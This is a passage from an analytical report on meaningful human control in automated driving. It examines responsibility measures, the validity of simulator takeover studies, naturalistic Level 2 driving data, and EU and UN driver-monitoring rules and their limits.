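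A high share can be equally misleading. An inspector who ignores the light and tosses a coin gets 100%, because the light doesn't help predict her choice. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory she would be responsible for relying on chance, but her individual decisions would not respond to reasons. If an inspector and a light are both always right, her share is zero even if she has covered the light with tape, because her choices match it anyway. The formula measures only what she adds beyond the machine's answer, which is less than what she causes.

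Douer and Meyer state that their model assumes the person knows how good she and the machine are, that neither changes, and that time plays no part. The model would therefore assign the same share of responsibility to a driver with half a second to respond and one with ten seconds if their choices showed the same pattern, though an investigator would judge them very differently.

Both measures also cover only the people and machines that act at the time. Engineers chose the threshold at which the light turns red, and managers chose to install it, but the formula counts the light's contribution as the machine's. Under the tracing condition, the responsible person can be one of those engineers. Douer and Meyer propose using their measure to quantify meaningful human control, because they assume such control requires some causal responsibility. If it does, the share should include everyone whose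 decisions shaped the outcome, and a low share for the user would not settle whether anyone had control.

### Feelings that count and feelings that don't

Whether a feeling is evidence of control, part of it or neither depends on the feeling. The statement "I had sufficient control" expresses a belief about ability, which can be false. In the triage task, ratings of control hardly changed when software took over all the decisions. Feeling in control is also not part of having control, because neither tracking nor tracing requires it. The people concerned may include engineers and legislators who have no feeling of control when the car brakes.

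Low ratings are more useful than high ones. Simulator participants who felt they lacked control could often say why, for example because the steering pushed against them or because they had trouble readjusting after an abrupt takeover. Engineers can use these complaints to look for obstacles that could delay a rescue, without assuming that satisfied drivers are safe.

Feeling responsible is closer to being part of tracing, because tracing requires moral awareness, the belief that one is answerable. A person can hold this belief without a sense of agency. One participant in the simulator said she knew she was the responsible party even when she was not actively controlling the car. Douer and Meyer's inspectors may have made a similar distinction. Poor inspectors with an accurate light rated their own contribution at 2.5 out of 7, but gave 4.3 to the statement that a human who uses the system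 remains responsible.

Other participants in the simulator did let their feelings in the moment affect how responsible they thought they were. They felt less responsible on a monotonous straight road, when they had taken their hands off the wheel, or when the steering forced them into a move. Direct measures of agency and responsibility may not change together. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) reports that people's implicit sense of agency rose in morally difficult situations, while the responsibility they reported fell when they worked with an AI. These results come from different comparisons and don't contradict each other, but they are a reason to ask people whether they consider themselves answerable rather than infer it from their sense of agency.

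Drivers in the Delft study gave high ratings for responsibility in both modes. George and colleagues take this to mean that telling people beforehand that they were responsible was enough for them to internalise it. But the participants had heard this from the researchers within the previous hour or so, and may just have repeated it. Researchers could test this by asking owners of real cars, who may only have clicked "accept" on a screen, or by asking the same participants again some weeks later.

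George and colleagues also worry that drivers may accept responsibility for failures they cannot prevent. A driver who rates her responsibility at 9 and reacts too late in every drive has the moral awareness that tracing requires, but not the ability.

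## Do simulator measurements carry over to the road?

The drivers who saved the motorcyclist in the Delft study were in a headset simulator, and most of the takeover times that reviewers have averaged also come from simulators. A simulator measure has absolute validity if it gives the same numbers as measurements on the road, and relative validity if it puts conditions in the same order. Suppose drivers in a simulator need 3 seconds to take over while watching the road and 4 seconds while holding a phone. The measure has absolute validity if drivers on a motorway also need 3 and 4 seconds, but only relative validity if they need 2 and 2.5 seconds.

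An engineer choosing between two warning sounds needs only relative validity. A regulator who wants to know whether drivers can respond within the 7 seconds a car allows needs absolute validity, because an error of one second could change the answer. A claim that the driver of a particular car could have taken control also requires absolute validity.

### Comparisons between simulator and road

In *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, a thesis from the University of Southampton, 12 people drove a Tesla on English motorways for about 20 minutes with a safety driver beside them. Every 30 to 45 seconds a voice asked them to take control or told them that automation was available. The thesis compares them with 12 people of similar age and the same sex who did the same task in a simulator. These are the median times the drivers took:

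| Change of control | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| From car to driver | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| From driver to car | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |

Drivers took control about 1.5 seconds faster on the motorway than in the simulator, so the simulator did not have absolute validity. The thesis nevertheless reports strong evidence of relative validity, because the simulator and motorway times correlated at 0.97. But that figure comes from sorting both sets of times from shortest to longest and pairing them off, and any two sorted lists will correlate, usually strongly. The result shows that both distributions have a similar shape, with a few very slow drivers, but it doesn't show that the simulator ranks conditions correctly. In the table's two conditions, taking control was slower than giving it up in the simulator but very slightly faster on the motorway.

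The equipment may account for some of the 1.5 seconds. Simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen, while Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers may also have been more used to driver assistance. Both groups were told to respond only when they felt it was safe, so the times reflect a comfortable pace rather than an emergency response.

Self-reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups, which the thesis presents as further support for the simulator. But with 12 people in each group, a real difference could easily go undetected. *Establishing driving simulator validity* (Himmels, Weigl and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem. It reviews validation studies, finds that their designs and statistical methods vary widely, and compares ordinary significance tests with equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference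 larger than a stated margin. *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity* (Himmels, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the field has no agreed standard for validation.

Other comparisons also find differences between simulator and road. In *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle*, drivers left their lane 0.48 times a minute in the simulator and 0.19 times a minute on the road. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, with average times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer. That range is larger than the gap between simulator and motorway in the Southampton thesis, so there is no single road value for a simulator to match.

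Relative validity can fail too. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) reports that urgency shortened takeover times in simple and medium-quality simulators but lengthened them in the most realistic ones. The paper describes the lengthening as unreasonable and suggests that other factors may have been involved. Whatever the cause, the two groups of simulators cannot both match the direction of urgency's effect on the road.

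How well behaviour transfers also depends on the manoeuvre. Rebling, Alphan and Nenninger (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared driving in CARLA, the software behind the Delft simulator, with real traffic filmed by drones. Simple lane changes matched closely. When a manoeuvre required planning, simulator drivers started too early and 26% of the time did not carry it out at all, largely because they had a narrow view and no rear view. Rebling and colleagues consider CARLA good enough for testing quick reactions. A sudden swerve in the Delft study may therefore transfer better than a decision about when to overtake, although the Delft participants wore headsets, which gave them a different view.

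### What differs from ordinary driving

Drivers in a simulator cannot be hurt in a crash. *When Context Dominates* (2026) suggests that the emotional consequences and pressures of real driving may affect how urgent a situation seems and how drivers respond. George and colleagues expect people who feel no danger to take more risks and give higher safety ratings. The Southampton thesis attributes the faster responses on the motorway partly to a greater sense of risk, which would mean simulators make drivers look slower than they are on the road.

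Frequent failures have the opposite effect. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant took over nine times, always 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had started. The timing was randomised, but participants still knew that a request was coming. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) acknowledges that reaction times from such experiments may be shorter than those in real driving, where people rarely need to intervene. Because the lack of danger and the expectation of failure affect reaction times in opposite directions, researchers cannot correct simulator times by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

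Simulator sessions are also short. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) notes that a few minutes of automation at a time is too short to show how boredom and fatigue change where people look. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues) reports that in simulators, longer periods of automation seem to lead to worse manual driving once the driver takes over.

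Participants have also just received instructions. The Southampton drivers were reminded that they were responsible for the car at all times, and the Delft drivers that the automation might fail to detect things correctly. An owner may have heard something similar from a dealer years ago, or may never have heard it at all.

Many participants are students. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), they had been driving for 3.6 years on average. Their youth may matter little for average takeover time, since the large meta-analysis found no clear effect of age. Inexperience with automation is a bigger problem. Many of the Delft participants had hardly used automated cars, so they had not had time to learn the system as an owner would or to develop an owner's bad habits.

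### Four weeks with partial automation

Researchers can observe such habits in naturalistic driving studies, which record people on their everyday trips without telling them where to go or when to use the automation. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent 29 people around Boston a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for four weeks each. Analysts used video to code how much of the time drivers spent on tasks that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups: A before the updates, B between them, and C after both. The table gives the percentage of driving time on motorways and similar roads that drivers spent on these tasks.

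| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| B | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| C | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 |

Groups A and B did less of this with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand during the first two weeks, but more during the last two. An experiment that ended after two weeks would therefore have ranked the two ways of driving in the opposite order. But the evidence for this reversal is thin. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the last two weeks, so its 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes. Group A's increase with Pilot Assist was not statistically significant when all the tasks were combined.

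Group C used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours, far more than the other groups, and spent about a third of that time on such tasks from the start. Its trainers had emphasised the benefits of the system, while the trainers of groups A and B had emphasised its limits. If the training made a difference, the Delft warnings may have made participants more vigilant than ordinary owners. The study can't show whether it did, because group C also had newer software and drove more.

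*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Tesla's Autopilot shows an alert when it detects no force on the steering wheel, and the alerts escalate if the driver does not respond. Over the month, the drivers learned how long they could ignore the road before the alerts escalated. Initial alerts rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles on Autopilot, while escalated alerts fell from 4.2 to 1.5.

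In the seconds around the initial alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks, and the share of time spent looking away from the road and the car's display rose by 9 points. But drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about as long to put one back in the fourth week (2.81 seconds) as in the first (2.77 seconds), so a reaction-time test would not have detected the decline in supervision. By the fourth week, drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after the alert ended.

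Mueller and colleagues analysed only the periods around alerts, so they don't know how attentive drivers were during the rest of each trip. They also had no usable gaze data for about a third of the initial alerts, often because of darkness or sunglasses. They can't tell whether behaviour had stabilised by the fourth week, or how much of the change came from drivers getting used to the car itself.

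### Interventions in real traffic

Naturalistic data can also show how drivers take over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 20-second recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. The recordings came from openpilot, driver-assistance software that either steered the car itself or recorded what the factory system was doing. Wang and Zhou removed turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, which left 6,206 takeovers.

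When drivers braked or steered to take over, they started before the automation switched off in 65.6% of cases, typically by less than a tenth of a second. The order depends partly on how the car detects an intervention and when it then switches the automation off, so a difference in switch-off time between two cars may come from their software rather than their drivers.

Danger often continued after the driver switched off the automation. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the driver took control. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. About a quarter of the conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds. A simulator study that records only the driver's first reaction would miss this period, although the Delft study did record the shortest time to collision.

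Wang and Zhou could not measure reaction time in the usual way, because nothing told the drivers to take over. They measured from the moment the automation switched off, which leaves open when an attentive driver should have acted. Part of their analysis could help to set that starting point. They use a quantity called looming, the speed at which a car approaches the one ahead divided by the gap between them:

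- Looming = closing speed / gap

A car that is 50 metres behind another and approaching at 5 metres per second has a looming value of 0.1 per second. Wang and Zhou fitted a model to how people brake after taking over, and used it to estimate what a human driver would have done during the preceding second. For every 0.01 per second by which the car's looming exceeded this estimate, the odds that the automation would be switched off in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%. A researcher could measure intervention latency from the moment the car begins to approach faster than human drivers usually would. However, knowing the excess improves predictions of takeovers only a little.

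Road data such as these recordings also have limits. Nobody staged the failures, so no two drivers faced the same one. Nearly all the analysis starts from a takeover, which excludes drivers who should have intervened but did not. The recordings include video of the road but not of the driver, and even video of the driver could not show what she expected the car to do. People who share their openpilot recordings are also unlikely to be typical drivers.

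Researchers can study drivers' thinking on the road, at least on a small scale. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues had eight professional driving assessors think aloud in real traffic jams, in a car where a human driver played the part of the automation. This method shows how people interpret the car's behaviour and a request to take over. But talking about a task may make people attend to it more, and professional assessors probably supervise a car better than most owners do.

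### The Delft study again

George and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence for a method and do not generalise them to other drivers. Some of their conclusions still hold outside the simulator. For example, a car on a fixed path can make people feel understood. One clear case is enough to show this, even if the effect is weaker on the road.

Shared control could also have an advantage over traded control on the road, even if the size of the advantage differs. In the simulator, drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations later in traded control, although the computer defined a reaction differently in the two modes. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), an article by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives some support from outside the simulator. It reports that drivers used to systems that let them share the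 steering are more inclined to take an active role in difficult situations than drivers whose systems switch off when they steer. The two groups own different cars, so other differences between them may contribute.

The reaction times themselves cannot be generalised to the road, because each participant met eight failures in about 14 minutes of automated driving, had been warned about them, and knew that the motorcyclist was not real. The high responsibility ratings do not show how responsible owners feel after a month of uneventful motorway driving. The study also did not test braking, because participants could only steer. In Wang and Zhou's review of 749 safety-critical takeovers, the most common situation (43%) was a car rapidly approaching the vehicle ahead, where drivers mostly need to brake.

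### What each measure can support

A driver's failure in a simulator is more informative than a success. If alert drivers who expect the automation to fail every two minutes still can't prevent a collision, ordinary owners will probably not do better when it fails once a year. This inference is weaker when the simulator drivers fail by a small margin. Drivers may respond faster on the road by a second or more, as in Southampton, so an attempt that comes half a second too late in the simulator might succeed there.

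| Simulator measure | What it can support about a car on sale | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | A ranking of warnings or control designs | Times from the real car with its own controls, including the slowest drivers and those who never respond |
| Intervention latency | That drivers cannot catch a certain failure, if they miss it by a wide margin | Rare, unannounced failures on a test track, with experienced owners |
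| Time to collision and steering | Which design makes a rescue easier | Recordings of real interventions, including the seconds after the takeover |
| Questions about the situation | Which display leaves drivers better informed | Questions during real drives, before and after weeks of use |
| Workload ratings | A comparison of designs, with caution | Ratings after long drives, together with gaze data |
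| Ratings of control and responsibility | That a design can mislead drivers | Owners' answers after months of use, checked against what they do |

Road data alone cannot fill the last column. Nobody can safely make a car steer towards a motorcyclist in traffic, and real failures differ from one another in many ways. A researcher could instead follow owners for some weeks, then bring them to a simulator or test track, stage one failure without warning, and ask them afterwards what they had expected the car to do. Each participant could be surprised only once, so the study would need many of them.

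*Steering through Time* (2026), a pilot study, combined long-term data with a simulator. Most participants were university students, and the takeovers were scripted. Participants often forgot to wear their sensors, especially at night, or skipped the daily survey, so the researchers lost some of the long-term data that the simulator could not provide.

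## How well does driver monitoring stand in for human control in cars on sale?

The volunteers in *Steering through Time* often forgot their sensors, but carmakers build them into new cars. A driver monitoring system uses these sensors to infer whether the driver is attentive or able to act, and it warns her or responds if she is not. Regulators now rely on these systems to check that a person is still supervising a Level 2 car. Driver monitoring therefore affects more people on the road than any other proxy for control.

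### What the sensors detect

The simplest way to check whether a driver's hands are on the steering wheel is to use the torque sensor that power steering already needs, which measures how hard the driver twists the wheel. On a straight road, a driver may rest both hands on the wheel so lightly that the system detects no hands. The sensor also can't distinguish a driver's hands from something else turning the wheel.

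Touch sensing solves the first problem. Electrodes in the steering wheel's rim measure capacitance, the ability to store electric charge, which changes when a hand touches the wheel. The car can therefore detect a light grip, but it still can't detect whether the driver would steer if she had to.

Camera systems light the driver's face with invisible infrared and film it. Software estimates the direction of gaze from the pupils and the reflections on the cornea, and works out whether the driver is looking at the road, a mirror or her lap. It also measures how far her eyelids have closed. PERCLOS, a common measure of drowsiness, is the proportion of time the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil.

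When something hides the driver's eyes, the software has to rely on head position. According to a study published by the European Commission, this gives only a rough estimate of where someone is looking. The crash-test programme Euro NCAP (2024) distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns her head away from the road, from "lizard" movements, in which she moves mostly her eyes. A system that tracks only the head will detect owl movements but miss many lizard movements, such as a driver lowering her eyes to a phone.

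Cars can also check for drowsiness without watching the driver. TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring* describes the first such system in a production car, Volvo's Driver Alert, which used a forward-facing camera to check whether the car was wandering in its lane. Many later cars monitor steering for movements typical of fatigue, and often take into account the length of the journey and the time of day. These methods work poorly under Level 2 automation because the car does most of the steering, which hides the errors that would reveal a tired driver.

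### Warnings in every new car

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires motor vehicles to have one system that warns drowsy drivers and another that warns distracted ones, whether or not the vehicle has automation. The distraction rule applies to new models from 7 July 2024 and to all new vehicles from 7 July 2026.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), the drowsiness system assesses alertness from the vehicle's own data, so it does not need a camera. According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, the system should recognise driving or steering patterns typical of fatigue. It must warn the driver when her drowsiness reaches level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a nine-point scale on which people rate themselves. At level 8, a person is sleepy and has to make some effort to stay awake. The annex circulated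 by the Council of the European Union requires the system to work at least on multi-lane roads with visible lane markings, so a carmaker could comply with a system that does nothing on a country lane.

The distraction system must follow the driver's gaze, and the European Commission set its limits in annexes to a 2023 regulation. At 50 kilometres an hour or more, the car must warn the driver after she has looked for 3.5 seconds at a low zone that includes her lap, the gear lever and usually the central display. Between 20 and 50 kilometres an hour, the limit is 6 seconds. Carmakers may add 1.5 seconds in conditions that disturb the system. The driver can switch off the warnings, but they come back the next time she starts the car.

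The zone covers downward glances but by default leaves out the windscreen, the windows and a margin around them, so a driver who stares at a shop through the side window may get no warning. The limits are also long compared with the evidence on risk. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, from the road-safety group the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), cites a 2006 naturalistic study in which glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The study on the Commission's website found recommended limits of 1.6 and 2 seconds. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers 126 metres in the 3.5 seconds that the EU allows.

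### Cars that steer

Stricter rules apply when the car does the steering. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers "driver control assistance systems", a legal name for Level 2 systems. It comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the international negotiations on vehicle rules. To be approved under it, a car must monitor both the driver's hands and eyes, and must judge the eyes at least by gaze, with head position as a supplement. However, the regulation does not apply to steering functions approved under the older Regulation 79, even if the car also controls its speed.

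If the driver looks away for 5 seconds, the car must prompt her to look at the road. Within another 3 seconds it must make the prompt more insistent, by sound or vibration, and within 5 seconds after that it must signal her to take control. If she still doesn't respond, it must bring itself to a stop. A similar sequence applies when she takes her hands off the wheel, but the first prompt may come up to 5 seconds later if the camera confirms that her eyes are on the road.

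UNECE (2025) then amended the regulation so that cars may let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, at up to 130 kilometres an hour, but must react sooner when the driver looks away. The limit is 5 seconds at up to 60 kilometres an hour and falls linearly to 3.5 seconds at 130. The United Nations (2025) notified member countries that the amendments were binding from 26 September 2025. Soon afterwards, BMW became the first manufacturer in Germany to win approval for a hands-off system under Regulation 171, as Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported.

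The limits for each stage add up to the longest time the rules allow before the car must act. The table shows these times in seconds, counted from the moment the driver looks away or lets go. Carmakers may warn earlier or skip stages.

| Situation | First request | Stronger request | Order to take control | Car begins its response to an unavailable driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes off the road | 5 | 8 | 13 | 18 |
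| Hands off the wheel, eyes on the road | 10 | 20 | No set time | 30 |
| Permitted hands-off driving at 130 km/h, eyes off the road | 3.5 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 16.5 |

At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 600 metres in 16.5 seconds. If the driver has fainted, the car could travel that far before it begins to stop, although it would continue to steer and keep its distance.

The amended rules also cover drivers who respond to a request without returning to the task. The car must treat a driver as looking at the road again only after her gaze has returned for at least 200 milliseconds, or longer if the situation calls for it. If she looks away again almost at once after a request, the car must repeat it right away. Designers must also prevent drivers from satisfying a hands-on request without taking hold of the wheel. After two orders to take control, or three insistent requests within half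 an hour, the car must switch off the assistance for at least 30 minutes.

Drivers of Level 3 cars don't have to watch the road, so UNECE's Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping requires the car to check instead that the driver is available to take over. The car must detect at least two signs of this within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Otherwise it must warn the driver and, if the warning lasts 15 seconds, prompt her to take control. It must prompt her immediately if she unbuckles her seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. The prompt must become more insistent within 4 seconds. Unless there is a severe failure, the car must keep driving for at least 10 seconds after the prompt before it begins a safe stop.

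The two regulations therefore give drivers different amounts of time. Ten seconds is longer than the combined takeover time and buffer in the studies collected by Liang and colleagues, which averages 8.65 seconds. A hands-off Level 2 car may wait until 5 seconds before a limit it has predicted to ask the driver to take hold of the wheel. The shorter time makes sense if the driver has been following the traffic all along, so safety depends on how well the camera can ensure that she has.

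### What comes next, and where

UN negotiators adopted further amendments to Regulation 171 in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. Countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them, so these amendments can't take effect before late December. The amendments would let cars start manoeuvres such as lane changes by themselves on roads other than motorways, and while the driver's hands are off the wheel. They would also tighten driver monitoring. In the records that GlobalAutoRegs collects, Norway's delegate welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the other changes bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

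In March 2026, countries adopted five new UN regulations, which, according to GlobalAutoRegs, were expected to take effect in October. At the same session, countries had before them a draft on drowsiness warning and another on distraction warning, which was based on the EU rule.

China's delegate told negotiators in January 2026 that China was developing its own driver-assistance standard. US authorities act mostly after something has gone wrong. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that manufacturers in the US must report crashes involving driver assistance to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while Europe has no central agency monitoring them. NHTSA can investigate a system and order a recall.

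NHTSA investigated how Tesla checks that drivers are engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US after the agency concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more warnings. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it said Autopilot combined a weak driver-engagement system with permissive operating capabilities, and found a critical gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It then opened an inquiry into the remedy, partly because owners had to opt in to some of the changes and could easily reverse them.

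The agency thus expected systems that let drivers hand over more of the driving to do more to keep them involved. A measure of control could apply this idea by scoring a car's monitoring relative to what its automation permits. The same check for hands on the wheel might then be adequate for a car that only keeps its lane but not for one that changes lanes by itself.

### Ratings

Rating organisations can demand more than the law does, because a carmaker that falls short only gets a worse rating. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published its first ratings of safeguards for partial automation in March 2024. To earn a good rating, a car must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands and escalate quickly through several kinds of alert. If the driver doesn't respond, it must slow down and keep the automation unavailable for the rest of the drive. Other criteria keep the driver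 involved in the driving. For instance, she must start or confirm every lane change, and the automation must not discourage her from steering along with it.

Of the 14 systems in that first round, IIHS rated 11 poor and two marginal. Only the Teammate system in a Lexus was acceptable, and none was good. These ratings are for the safeguards, so a poor rating doesn't show that the car's owners are inattentive.

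The criterion on lane changes conflicts with the direction of the UN rules, which since 2025 have let a car start some lane changes without asking the driver. A feature could be legal in Europe and still lower a car's IIHS score. The criterion also comes closer than camera monitoring to the philosophers' idea of control, because the driver's decision to confirm a lane change affects what the car does. If a camera only checks that she is watching, the car changes lanes whether or not she agrees.

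Euro NCAP's November 2024 draft protocol on driver engagement covers warnings for distracted and impaired drivers. It also defines a "high sensitivity mode", in which the car's safety systems warn or intervene earlier to compensate for the driver's state. The car would respond to that state as well as report it to the driver.

### Missed drivers and false alarms

A monitoring system can fail by missing an inattentive driver or by warning an attentive one. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. If a carmaker shortens the time allowed for looking away, the car will catch more distracted drivers but also warn more drivers who were checking something relevant.

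False alarms can outnumber correct ones even in a good system, because most drivers are attentive most of the time. Suppose a driver is distracted in 5% of the moments the system assesses, and the system detects 90% of these but wrongly raises an alarm in 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 moments, it will warn correctly in 45 and wrongly in about 48. A driver who has learned that many warnings are false may ignore them or, as the EU rule allows, turn them off. The rule's general requirements include minimising false alarms under real driving conditions, but they give no figure.

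In the EU's official check of the distraction system, authorities need to test a car with only one driver, who by default wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair. Carmakers may choose to include drivers with these features. The test verifies that the warning works for a face that is easy to track, but it gives little evidence of how often the warning fails across the population. Difficult conditions are common, as the missing gaze data in Mueller and colleagues' Tesla study illustrate.

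The same study provides some of the best evidence on how monitoring changes behaviour over time. Escalated alerts became rarer as drivers learned how long they could ignore the road, so supervision would have seemed to improve, if judged by the number of these alerts, during a month in which it got worse. The monitoring influenced the drivers, who put their hands back on the wheel before the car escalated, but they seem to have begun to treat the alert as the limit of what they could do.

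It is less clear whether monitoring prevents crashes. Long glances away from the road are linked to crashes, which is a reason to expect some benefit, but the drivers who look away longest may differ from others in other ways, and a warning may not change what they do next. When negotiators discussed the latest amendments to Regulation 171 in January 2026, the delegates of China and Norway asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The head of the responsible task force replied that each new version had added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. The chair of the session said the group would welcome safety data from any delegation. By May 2026, when UN countries had allowed hands-off driving for eight months, the task force was asking for feedback on how the existing rules had worked in practice.

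### Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel

The validity of driver monitoring is a bigger problem than its accuracy. Even if a camera determined without error where a driver was looking, she might be looking at a stationary lorry and expecting the car to brake for it, because she doesn't know that the car often fails to. In terms of situation awareness, the camera records whether she could have perceived the lorry, but not whether she understands what it means or what will happen next. UNECE acknowledges part of this in the introduction to Regulation 171, which says that monitoring looks for physical signs of disengagement and cannot currently assess cognitive disengagement directly. ETSC similarly objects to hands-off driving because a driver can look ahead while thinking about something else.

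The amended regulation does try to assess the driver's attention indirectly. During hands-off driving, the car must detect when the driver's gaze hasn't moved for a significant time and prompt her to look at the road. The rationale is that people who are following traffic look around, while a fixed stare suggests daydreaming or drowsiness. This is a better proxy for attention than gaze direction alone, but it can miss inattention, since a driver admiring the landscape ahead will also move her eyes a good deal.

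Hands on the wheel are no better evidence of readiness. Heikoop and colleagues count 81 kinds of reasoned behaviour that a Level 2 driver needs, and holding the wheel is not evidence of any of them. It may save the driver the fraction of a second it takes to reach for the wheel. Even this readiness doesn't track attention, since drivers in the Tesla study put a hand back no more slowly as their supervision declined. Completely inattentive drivers can also pass some hands-on checks, and drivers' own accounts confirm that people treat such checks as a chore.

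Monitoring is least relevant to the driver's understanding of the system, which tracing requires. Under Regulation 171, carmakers must publish clear, free information on what the system can and cannot do, and must not mislead customers about it. But UNECE concedes in the introduction that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand this information. A driver could pass every monitoring check on a 500-kilometre journey and still wrongly believe that her car recognises red lights.

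### Warnings and blame

A record of warnings can change how people judge a crash even if the warnings did not help the driver prevent it. Suppose a driver looks at her phone on a motorway. Her car warns her after 5 seconds and again, more forcefully, after 8. She looks up at 9 seconds, by which time the car has drifted towards a barrier and she has half a second left. The record shows two warnings and a late response, and an investigator could fairly conclude that she neglected her duty. But the warnings did not give her enough time to prevent the crash. Engineers decided how long she could look away before the first warning, and others decided that the car could steer on that road, but the record may not include these decisions.

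In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human absorbs the blame for a system over which she had limited control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Regulation 171 is open to this worry because it lets the car do more while leaving all responsibility with the driver. UNECE confirms this allocation of responsibility in the introduction, and also states that drivers will probably supervise less as systems improve. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would want the driver's responsibility to be no greater than her ability and authority to control the car. If the rules fix her responsibility while her ability and authority decline, warnings cannot restore the match between them.

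EU law forbids carmakers to give third parties the data from drowsiness and distraction warnings, and requires the systems to delete the data immediately after processing, so the police could not obtain a list of these warnings after a crash. But the wording of the ban covers only the two warning systems that every new car must have. The distraction warning may switch itself off while a Level 2 system with its own monitoring is active, and the ban does not expressly extend to that monitoring, which matters most for the argument.

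Records can also point to causes other than the driver. Under the amended Regulation 171, carmakers must inform the authorities without undue delay of serious crashes they learn of in which the assistance was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. A crash must therefore be reported even if the driver grabbed the wheel just before the impact. If many drivers of one model look up too late at the same kind of junction, the pattern is evidence about the design. Such records help with tracing because they connect the car's behaviour to engineers who can learn from it and answer for it. Analyses of fatal crashes have drawn on such data.

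Warnings may also strengthen the driver's part in tracing. A Level 2 car must now remind the driver to stay involved no later than the first time the system becomes active after the car is started. A reminder on every trip is more likely to make drivers feel responsible than terms they accepted on a screen when they bought the car. But people also stop noticing messages they see every day, and reminders don't give drivers more time to react.

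### Monitoring as a necessary minimum

Defenders of monitoring can accept most of this and still claim that a driver who fails the checks is not in control, even if passing them doesn't show that a driver is. A sleeping driver cannot supervise a Level 2 car, whatever she knows about it and however responsible she feels. Awareness probes and reaction times are also better at ruling out control than at confirming it, but monitoring can rule it out on every trip, for every driver and without an experimenter in the car.

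Unlike the other measures, monitoring also produces a result that the car can act on. The Tesla that hit a lorry in 2016 failed to respond to its driver's wish to arrive safely, partly because it did not detect that he was unable to intervene. A car that stops when its driver is unresponsive responds to that wish, and to other road users' interest in not meeting an unsupervised car. Monitoring can therefore improve tracking, although it is weak evidence for tracing. To assess this improvement, an evaluator would test whether, and how soon, the car slows down when a driver stops responding, and would not need to know what the driver was thinking.

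The defence is weaker where the checks allow the inattention they are meant to exclude. A driver who has looked away for 4 seconds lacks the minimum of attention during that time, yet under the general limit in Regulation 171 the car need not warn her until 5 seconds have passed. It is also doubtful whether each check corresponds to a necessary condition for control. Regulators required hands on the wheel until 2025, then dropped the requirement on motorways for cars with sufficiently good eye tracking. Since they let eye tracking replace it, they evidently regarded holding the wheel as a sign of attention rather than as necessary for control.

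Meaningful human control does not require an attentive driver in every system. A Level 4 shuttle can be under such control with everyone on board asleep. In a Level 2 car, the driver would also need some knowledge of what the car cannot do, which no sensor on the market detects. Under the amended rules, a car that locks a driver out for inattention must ask her to read the information on how the system works, but it need not check that she has. A carmaker could add a few questions about the system's limits before unlocking it, and her answers would be better evidence of understanding than a record of her watching the road, however long.

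## What do drivers' accounts of real cars show about tracking and tracing?

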